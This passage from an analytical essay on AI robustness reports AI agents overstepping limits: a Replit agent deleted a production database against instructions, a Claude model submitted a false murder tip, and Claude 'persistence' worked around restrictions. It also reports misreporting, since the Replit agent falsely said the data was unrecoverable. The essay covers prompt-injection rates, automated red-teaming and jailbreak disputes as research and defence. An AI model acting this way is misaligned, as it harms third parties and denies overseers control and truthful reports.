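However, attempts are rarely independent. An attack with an average success rate of 0.1% could work every time in one of 1,000 situations and never in the other 999. An attacker who faces one of these situations at random then has a 0.1% chance of success, no matter how often they try. Repeating the same text to a model that reliably ignores it is also pointless.

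Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, show how large the difference can be. According to VentureBeat, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98% after 20 attempts. The actual figure was 78.6% after 200, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. (With safeguards it was 57.1%. These two percentages are what 11 and 8 out of 14 would give, so the test may have included very few situations.)

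Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who learns from each failed attempt is more likely to succeed on the next, so a success rate measured on first attempts will underestimate the rate on later ones.

The clinic has some control over n. It can lock an account after several suspicious messages, which makes it harder for the man with the tablets to keep trying. It can't stop the seller this way, because the seller's attack arrives through a web page. The seller could also open an ordinary patient account and ask innocent questions about the supplement to check whether the latest version of the page has worked.

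### What current models withstand

Developers often report direct and indirect injections separately. Direct injections arrive in the conversation itself, while indirect ones arrive through tools and outside content, as the seller's does. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for that model, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded at nearly 300 times the rate of direct ones. If each indirect attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports the same weakness in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, which had low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks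 through tools.

Anthropic's models became much more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary from April, compares Opus 4.6 with the later Mythos Preview. In computer use with extended reasoning, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. In web browsing without safeguards, the rate fell from 80.41% to 0.68%, or one case in 148. Adding safeguards around Opus 4.6 cut its browsing rate to 7.43%.

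For coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the rate for each attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower, as results for an older model illustrate. VentureBeat gives a rate of zero over 200 attempts for Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. Attack success rates depend on the attacker as well as the model, and the two tests probably used attacks of different strength, so the higher rates for the newer models do not show that Anthropic's models got worse.

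The security company Gray Swan created a shared test that developers don't run themselves. It worked with several developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The test has 37 scenarios, based on attacks from public competitions, in which an injected instruction is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. According to Anthropic's September card, Fable 5.1 is the company's most robust model to date on this test. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 was at least as robust as Fable 5 in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing.

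Defences that pass a fixed set of tests can do much worse against attackers who adapt. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for making other models fail, and rewarded the defending models for resisting it and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of an existing injection test set that it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. It could make nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5 fail.

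OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The success rate of attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" also fell, from more than 95% against GPT-5.1 to below 10%. This is real progress, but GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so the 0.05% figure is weaker evidence about attackers who work differently. Even at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

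Results for attacks by users are harder to compare because people disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have got past the safeguards of Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Such information could count as a failure if the model is supposed to avoid the subject entirely, but may not if it is only supposed to avoid giving dangerous help. Anthropic's distinction is reasonable, but the company was judging its own product. It also says in its September card that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

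How a model responds to plain prohibited requests depends on the safeguards around it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 such requests, for things like malware, running each ten times without the extra safeguards Anthropic may add in its products. The model refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs and failed to refuse in about 59.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested the model's biological safeguards before its November release. With the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout. Users would therefore probably have been refused even without the fix, but only because the other safeguards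 made up for the model's own failure to refuse.

### Limiting what the system may do

No one has found a complete defence. Freiesleben and Grote report that common defences for classifiers tend to work only against certain attacks, and that separating legitimate patterns from the ones attackers exploit is extremely hard. The robustness of language models has recently improved much faster than that assessment might suggest, but failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. Anyone who connects a model to something important should therefore also ask what happens when an attack succeeds.

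Developers already add defences around the model for this reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside training. Anthropic inspects tool results for injected instructions and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each layer misses 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% get through, but if both layers miss the same attacks, the figure could be as high as 5%. Some independence is plausible because the layers check different things, but an attacker who knows about both will look for an attack that gets past both.

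Limits on what a system can do can work even when it doesn't recognise an attack. If the clinic allows its assistant to search only a list of approved medical sites, the seller's page never reaches the model, however it is worded. If the part of the system that reads web pages can't open patient records or send prescriptions, an instruction on a page can't make it do either. Designers have to choose these limits with attacks in mind. The vending machine's agent had a minimum price of 50 cents, which capped the loss on each item but was far too low for expensive goods.

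Every limit also makes the system less useful. A patient who asks about a new supplement may find that no approved site mentions it. OpenAI points out that a model that does less is "naturally harder to attack", but denies that this is useful robustness. For example, an assistant that answered every question with "ask your pharmacist" would be nearly immune to prompt injection, but patients would get almost no help from it.

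Making the model itself more resistant seems to worsen its ordinary performance in some cases but not others. According to Freiesleben and Grote, some defences for classifiers may reduce ordinary accuracy because they restrict the patterns that a model can use. OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than its predecessor and refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but also refused harmless requests more often. Giving a weaker answer instead of a refusal can reduce this problem. For instance, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's products can have an older model answer it.

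The clinic might weigh its options as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose its agent reads 200 pages with injected instructions in a year, and 1% of these attacks lead to a wrong prescription. The expected number of wrong prescriptions is then two a year. If a pharmacist must approve every prescription and catches 90% of the wrong ones, the expected number falls to 0.2. A model ten times as resistant would achieve the same without the pharmacist, and using both would reduce the number to 0.02. But if the agent writes 20,000 prescriptions a year and each takes a minute to check, the pharmacist would spend about 333 hours a year on approvals.

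Those hours would probably be worth spending, since the pharmacist would also catch ordinary mistakes and a wrong prescription can kill someone. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every reply about opening hours would not be worth the time. Limits make the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, and where having to ask first does little to reduce the system's usefulness. As models become more resistant to attack, the clinic can reasonably relax some limits, but a more capable agent with wider access is also a more attractive target.

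Limits on the assistant's actions do not protect the patient with the blood-pressure tablets if it can still read the seller's page, because its answer alone can lead her to stop taking the tablets. The clinic has to restrict what the assistant reads, use a model that resists the instruction, or have the assistant send anyone thinking of stopping a prescribed medicine to a pharmacist.

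## Misuse as a failure of robustness

Suppose a fraudster asks a language model for an email in which a bank politely warns a customer about an unusual payment. The model writes a flawless one, and he adds a link to a fake login page and sends it to ten thousand pensioners. By most performance measures, the model has done very well, because it followed the instructions and would have written an equally good email for the bank's own staff.

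In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target could be the share of requests that the model completes to the user's satisfaction, and the modifier could be the user's intentions. A model that helps everybody equally well is then perfectly robust. If its developer trains it to refuse fraudsters, the target drops whenever the user is a fraudster. The safeguard therefore makes the model less robust, which is an odd result for a principle meant to prevent harm.

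### Whether misuse belongs under robustness

The OECD avoids this result by including safety in what it requires of a system. Its phrase "misuse, or other adverse conditions" suggests that misuse is one of the conditions a robust system should withstand. But the title of Principle 1.4 also names security and safety, so misuse could belong under either instead.

Laine and colleagues treat misuse as a separate principle, though they also discuss jailbreaks and intentional misuse under non-maleficence. They got their headings by grouping other people's lists, so the headings show how writers use the words but not whether misuse is a failure of robustness. There is still a decent argument for a separate principle, because robustness is about whether something stays stable, and a developer can't work out from facts about stability which uses are wrong.

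Defining the target as the share of responses that comply with a written acceptable-use policy settles part of the dispute. The bank email then counts as a failure if the policy rules out help with fraud. A jailbreak counts as a failure of robustness because rewording the request changes that share. The OECD's classification works well for judging whether safeguards hold. The policy itself has to come from elsewhere, such as law or ethics, and on that point Laine and colleagues have a good case for a separate principle.

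The formula still measures only stability. A model with no safeguards helps with fraud however the request is worded, so a tester who only rewords harmful requests and looks for changes would give it a perfect score. To expose the problem, the tester has to compare the model's responses to harmful and honest users, or set a minimum level that the target must reach.

### A manual, a lethal dose and a fraud in pieces

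A language model that explains in general terms how to open common locks without a key seems no worse than a locksmith's manual that teaches the same techniques. Few people would call the manual defective if a burglar bought a copy. Its publisher has presumably decided that selling it to any adult is acceptable, since locksmiths need the knowledge and a burglar can usually get in by breaking a window.

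However, a model can respond to what the reader tells it. If someone writes that his neighbour is away until Sunday and asks how to open her back door without leaving marks, almost nobody would find an answer acceptable. The same paragraph about locks can be acceptable in one conversation and not in another, so the target has to be the response in its context.

Sometimes the context doesn't distinguish misuse from legitimate use. A nurse asks the clinic's assistant how much paracetamol is lethal, because a patient has just swallowed a lot of it. A stranger who wants to poison someone types the same words. Because the model receives identical tokens, its probability of giving any particular answer is the same in both cases. If the policy requires the figure for the nurse and forbids it for the stranger, no amount of training can make a model comply.

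The clinic could change the policy so that the system tells everyone who asks that an overdose can be fatal even if the person feels well at first, and that they should get emergency help immediately. This would serve most people who might ask, including a parent whose toddler has found the tablets, but the nurse may need more information. The clinic could instead change the input by having nurses log in, so that the system can tell them from other users.

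The fraudster can also split his project into harmless requests. On separate days, he asks for the bank's email, a Polish translation of it, a web form that collects names and card numbers, and advice on sending bulk email. Honest businesses ask for all of these every day, so a tester who judges each response separately will find all four acceptable.

Catching him requires the target to cover the whole series of requests, so someone must keep records and connect the requests. He can then open four accounts or use four companies' models. No single developer would then have seen anything that looks like fraud, and no test of a single model would reveal the problem.

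### The argument for prevention by developers

Defining the target doesn't tell us who should protect people from misuse. The following argument gives at least part of the job to developers:

1. Developers can foresee that people will misuse their models.
2. By supplying the models, developers contribute to the resulting harm.
3. Developers can reduce this harm at reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who foreseeably contributes to serious harm, and can reduce it at reasonable cost, ought to do so.
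5. So developers ought to reduce the misuse of their models.

Premise 4 is a general claim about duties and risk, and most of the disagreement about AI concerns the other three.

Developers can foresee some kinds of crime without being able to predict any particular one, and public officials have themselves forecast that generative models will be used in cyberattacks. This is true even though, as Laine and colleagues note, people may also misuse generative systems in ways that the creators never anticipated. The usual objection to the premise about foresight is that a generative model is a general-purpose tool, and we don't expect the makers of kitchen knives to prevent stabbings, although they know that a few customers will stab someone.

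*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In September, David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

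That changed within about two months. In late November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers take software that security teams built for red teaming, in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a computer system and exploit them. They run it on cheap open models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers. The agents work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little. One such framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

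The report is good evidence that developers can foresee this kind of misuse, but weaker evidence about how much harm the models add. Martin gives no figures for the rise, and the attacks are "noisy" (easy to detect), so the agency may notice a larger share of them than of quieter attacks. The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so the organisations under attack could stop much of the harm themselves.

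The comparison with knives also fails for models that run on the developer's own computers. A knife maker isn't present when somebody uses the knife, but the developer's system receives every request and produces every answer. The developer is therefore more like a locksmith who comes to the house than the publisher of the locksmith's manual, and we expect a locksmith to ask whose house it is.

### When the user does the wrong

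One objection to the premise about contribution is that of the intervening wrongdoer. If a competent adult freely decides to commit a crime, the objection goes, the responsibility is theirs and doesn't pass back to whoever supplied the tool.

The social media platform X took roughly this position in January 2026. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a new feature that let X users alter photographs, and many used it to undress women and children in pictures. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that when Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation, X pointed to an earlier statement that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content will suffer the consequences.

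The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that, by a conservative estimate, at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

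The figure for children rests on about 100 images, or 0.5% of the sample. Sampling error alone therefore gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, which is wide in relative terms, but the scale is clear. A more serious limitation, which Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, is that the centre did not assess whether the people shown had consented to the edits. The 3 million is therefore an upper estimate of the non-consensual images in that period. The figure for children is unaffected because children cannot give valid consent.

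The users plainly did wrong, but the company may have too. One party's responsibility need not reduce another's. If a caretaker gives keys to anyone who asks, a burglar who uses them is fully to blame for the burglary, and the caretaker is still to blame for handing them over.

Grok's contribution was also unusually direct. The user supplied a photograph and a sentence, and the system made the image and posted it publicly. The model that wrote the bank email contributed much less, since the fraudster could have copied a genuine one from his own inbox. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the harmful material the system produces and how easily the user could have got it elsewhere.

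Users mostly didn't seem to need a jailbreak to get these images, so the main problem was a missing safeguard rather than one that failed under attack. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's own account about "lapses in safeguards", although a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer thinks. The companies then limited the image tools to paying users, blocked them in places where such images are illegal, and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. X's restrictions came on 14 January, about two weeks after the surge of images began, which suggests that it could have acted earlier without giving up too much. Engadget notes, however, that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images.

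The European Union has since adopted a rule that closely matches the argument for prevention. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A business that uses a system to make such material also breaks the ban, so the system's maker and its user can both be at fault. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

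In July, the British Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, after users of the chatbot had sexualised her likeness. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, describes the case as a test of an AI company's liability for its system's outputs.

### Refusals, filters and tiers

One way developers reduce misuse is refusal training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and ideally also similar-looking harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model learns a tendency from these examples rather than a rule, so it sometimes complies with harmful requests that are worded unusually.

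A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so someone has to decide how many harmless requests to block in order to stop more harmful ones.

Neither method can distinguish the nurse from the stranger, because both work from the same text. Tiered access adds the missing information by giving different people different versions of a system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for their field.

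This is a sensible answer to the problem of identical questions, but it moves some of the difficulty to the application process. The developer checks the organisation but not the intentions of each employee. Legitimate independent researchers may find it hard to apply. Access can also leak, as the illegal resellers in the NCSC's report show, so the developer still has to monitor what verified customers do.

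### What a million requests cost

The objection to the premise about reasonable cost is that safeguards also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Harmful requests are rare in most settings, so most of what even an accurate filter blocks is harmless. If a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

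| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 1.9% of the blocked requests are harmful, so the filter blocks about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. To reach a one-to-one ratio, the developer would have to cut the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

Whether the filter is worth having depends on what the harmful requests are for and what people do after a refusal. It is worth annoying 53 biology students to stop one person from getting help with making a dangerous virus, but not to stop one person from getting an insulting limerick. After a refusal, a determined fraudster will reword the request or try another company's model, whereas someone with an honest question may well give up. The 95 blocked requests therefore overstate the harm prevented by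 more than the 5,000 overstate the inconvenience.

The developer can improve the ratio with a second, more careful check on the 5,095 requests that the filter flags. If this check confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 90 harmful requests and only 100 harmless ones. This optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

Grok's case was different because the unwanted requests were common. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 65% of the images in its sample as sexualised. In a million images with that share, a filter with the same error rates would have stopped 617,500 sexualised images and wrongly blocked 1,750 others. Even if many of the people shown had consented, over-refusal would have been a weak reason for having no filter.

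In biology, by contrast, over-refusal has been a problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the safeguards on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, so that they blocked about 85% less in biology. If the mix of requests stayed the same, Anthropic would now answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests it had previously blocked. The company wanted to reduce false positives, so it had apparently concluded that most of the old blocks were mistakes or did more harm than good.

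The figure doesn't show what share of all harmless biology requests the old safeguards blocked, or how many harmful ones the new safeguards let through. Anthropic also continued to block dual-use work, which could serve both medicine and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The nurse's question about paracetamol also falls under toxicology. Anthropic is presumably concerned about nerve agents rather than painkillers, but a filter has to distinguish them by the wording of a request, and researchers whose work is close to the boundary will continue to get refusals.

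Safeguards against misuse can reduce privacy and restrict speech, and a count of blocked requests doesn't measure either effect. To connect the fraudster's four requests, a developer has to store and analyse conversations, nearly all of which belong to honest people who may have discussed their health or marriage. Tiered access requires people to reveal who they are. A safeguard that blocks convincing scam emails can also block a novelist, a journalist or a bank's training department, who might all have good reasons to want one.

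In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's legislators accept that their ban on intimate images interferes with freedom of expression, but defend the interference as narrow. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented, and only if the system increases the nudity or explicitness. Developers can still build image generators and need only add safeguards that are reasonable for the system. A rule against helping with fraud would be much harder to draw so narrowly, because a scam email looks the same whether a criminal or a novelist asked for it.

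The argument for prevention therefore doesn't support a general duty to prevent all misuse. It is weak for a model that explains how locks work, but very strong for a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers on request, because the harm is serious, the system produces it directly, and few people have a good reason to want such images.

### Weights that anyone can download

Misuse is harder to prevent when a developer publishes a model's weights, which lets anyone run the model on their own computers. Filters, monitoring and access rules are separate from the model and normally run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

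Refusal training does come with the weights, but a user can undo it by training the model further on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. Removing dangerous material from the training data is probably more durable, because the user would then have to supply the missing knowledge. However, it does little to prevent fraud, since faking a bank's email takes the same knowledge as writing any other email. If the developer later discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies that people already have.

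The EU's recitals allow for this difference. They say that companies with effective control over a system, for instance through a web interface, could be expected to track and report misuse. When someone gets around the safeguards, the corrective measures must be reasonable given how the company released the system, and the recitals specifically mention open-source releases. This is fair to developers who can't do more, but it means that a company can reduce its later legal obligations by giving up control at the start.

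There are still good reasons to publish weights. The clinic could run an open model on its own computers so that patients' messages never leave the building, though it would then have to supply the filters and monitoring itself. Outside researchers could also study the model in detail. But according to the NCSC's report, cheap and capable open models helped make the autumn's attacks possible.

The developer of an open model has its last good chance to prevent misuse before publishing the model. Testing how often the model refuses harmful requests is of limited use, because the people who most want to misuse it can remove the refusals. The developer needs to find out what the model can do once the refusals are removed.

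## Which failures matter most to users and society

The clinic can't prevent every failure of its assistant, so it has to decide which to prevent first. Counting mistakes is little help, because giving one patient the wrong opening hours counts the same as giving another the wrong dose of warfarin.

### What makes one failure worse than another

Failures differ most obviously in severity. Wrong opening hours cost a patient a bus fare, but a wrong dose may kill her. Severity also depends on the person, since two Nurofen tablets are harmless to most adults but dangerous to some elderly people.

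Some harms can also be undone. A patient who stops her blood-pressure tablets for a day can start taking them again, but if she has a stroke in the meantime she may never fully recover. Whether a harm can be undone often depends on how soon someone catches the mistake. A pharmacist can cancel a wrong prescription until the patient swallows the tablets, so a short delay before each prescription goes out would make more of the agent's mistakes reversible.

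A mistake also does less harm if the user notices it. Suppose the assistant garbles 1% of its answers and patients notice 95% of these. It gives a plausible but wrong dose in another 0.1% of answers, and patients notice only 10% of those. Garbling then misleads patients in 0.05% of answers and wrong doses mislead them in 0.09%, although garbling is ten times as common.

It also matters whether the people harmed chose the risk. A patient who knows the assistant makes mistakes, and could have phoned a pharmacist instead, has accepted some risk in return for a quick answer. Someone may not have accepted that risk if another person typed the question for them, and victims of misuse never accept it.

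The last consideration is how many people a failure harms at once. A small hospital can admit a hundred patients over a year, but the same hundred arriving in one afternoon could overwhelm it, harming people who have never used the assistant. Failures can also repeatedly harm the same people, as when a system serves some groups worse than others.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) aim to make failures detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. These are three of the five considerations, and an engineer can work on them by studying the system. The other two, who agreed to the risk and who will suffer together, require looking at the people around it.

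### Probability times severity

To compare failures that differ in both frequency and severity, Rabanser and colleagues use a classic formula from risk analysis:

risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The expected severity of an agent's rule violations is the probability that it breaks one of its rules multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur. The formula works equally well for other harmful failures.

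Two hypothetical assistants each handle a million uses. The slow assistant wastes a minute of the user's time in 2% of them. The dangerous assistant sends one user in 10,000 to hospital for three days.

| | Slow assistant | Dangerous assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.01% |
| Failures in a million uses | 20,000 | 100 |
| Time lost per failure | 1 minute | 4,320 minutes |
| Total time lost | 20,000 minutes (14 days) | 432,000 minutes (300 days) |

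The slow assistant fails 200 times as often, but users lose about 22 times as much time to the dangerous one, not counting pain or lasting damage. The slow assistant would be worse only if a hospital visit took up less than 200 minutes of a user's time.

The result depends heavily on the severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues weight a violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If a wasted minute counted as low and a hospital stay as high, the slow assistant would have a risk of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and the dangerous one 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001. The slow assistant would look fifty times riskier because on this scale the worst violation is only four times as bad as the mildest. They designed the scale for broken rules, and wasting a minute may not break any, but anyone who uses the formula in a clinic needs a scale on which a stroke counts as thousands of times worse than a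 delay.

### Why rare, severe failures may need their own limit

The formula can also mislead because its second factor is an average. Suppose an agent commits a minor violation in 10% of its tasks and never a severe one. On the same scale, its risk is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. After an update, it commits minor violations in 4% of tasks and severe ones in 1%, so its risk is 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.02. The calculated risk has fallen, even though the agent now commits a severe violation in one of every hundred tasks.

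Rabanser and colleagues address this kind of problem by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They treat any worsening of their safety metrics as a breach of a separate "hard constraint". The example above suggests also limiting severe failures separately, since a safety score that mixes mild and severe violations can still hide the severe ones. Aviation already does this, since an airline can't make up for a crash by being punctual. The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues.

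There is also a moral argument for such a limit. Suppose the dangerous assistant saves every user half a minute. Over a million uses, it saves 500,000 minutes and loses 432,000, so users gain time on average. That average gain seems a poor justification to offer the hundred people in hospital. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television transmitter station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon holds that we should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer stands to lose anything comparable. If he is right, saving many users half a minute each does not outweigh one person's stroke.

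One objection is that we accept such trade-offs all the time. A speed limit of 5 mph would save many lives, but almost nobody wants one. So the limit on severe failures can't reasonably be zero, and someone has to pick a number. A limit can also increase harm. If 300 of those million users would have ended up in hospital without the assistant, because they had nobody to ask, then banning it would put 200 more people in hospital. I think the limit should therefore depend on what users would otherwise do. The average is still a poor measure, because it hides the hundred hospital stays whatever the alternative is.

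### Judging real failures by these criteria

Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, despite instructions not to. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, reported in July 2025 that the agent had told him the data couldn't be restored, but that he then restored it. The loss was severe but easy to notice and reversible. The agent's false statement was arguably more dangerous than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have given up on the data. Lemkin had chosen to try an experimental tool, though he had expressly forbidden this use of it, while the people whose records were in the database had no say in the matter.

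A failure at Anthropic in July 2026 did much less damage but looks worse on some of the other criteria. The company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the form with a claim that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

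Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is right about the outcome, because the tip went to spam and never reached a detective. But the police did not explain why it went to spam, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's safeguards played a part. A detective who believed the tip might have questioned an innocent person or raised the hopes of the victim's family, none of whom had agreed to be part of a company's experiment. The failure was also hard to notice. ABC News reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

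According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic says most of the actions it reported came from "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false police tip looks like an exception, since no instruction prohibited it. A longer list of forbidden actions would have helped here, but nobody can list everything a sensible person wouldn't do on a murder inquiry's website.

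The most serious failures involve people in distress. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly directs someone who mentions suicide to a helpline, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. That same month, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI after their child, who had talked with ChatGPT for months, died by suicide.

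Death is the most severe harm, and it is irreversible. The model's answers may change gradually, which is hard for a person in crisis to notice. A warning on the website doesn't mean much to someone in that state either, so it is hard to say that the user chose the risk. Averages are also especially misleading here. If one conversation in 1,000 is long enough to weaken the safeguards, and they fail in a fifth of those, the failure rate over all conversations is only 0.02%. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since its statement, so the statement is no guide to how often current models fail in this way. But it does show that testers who use only short conversations can miss the failures that matter most.

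### When different institutions make the same mistake

An employer who wrongly rejects a good applicant does limited harm if other employers are hiring and don't make the same mistake. Suppose ten employers each screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of them. The employers might use ten systems with unrelated errors, or all use one system that gives the same verdict on an applicant every time.

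| | Ten unrelated systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with no wrongful rejection | about 349 | 900 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 100 |

Each employer sees the same error rate whether it shares a system with the others or uses its own, so it has no reason to complain. But when employers share a system, 100 people can't get an interview anywhere, and a mistake that would have been easy to reverse becomes nearly permanent. Errors that coincide like this are called correlated.

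Correlation also weakens second opinions. A patient who doubts the clinic's assistant may ask another chatbot, and if the two agree, she will probably believe them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. With error rates of 10% and 5%, unrelated errors coincide on 0.5% of false claims. If the second model makes only mistakes that the first also makes, their errors coincide on 5%. A correlation of 0.26 gives about 2.2%, which means the second model accepts about 22% of the false claims that the first accepts, compared with 5% if their errors were unrelated.

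Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairs of models accept the same false claims, using 15 models with downloadable weights. Each model judged whether statements in five datasets were true. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes too often, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. In the worst condition, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

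Getting the second opinion from a different company's model helped surprisingly little when Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. According to the formula, this happens because the models' own error rates contribute about as much to shared errors as the correlation does. The accuracy of the second model therefore matters more than which company made it.

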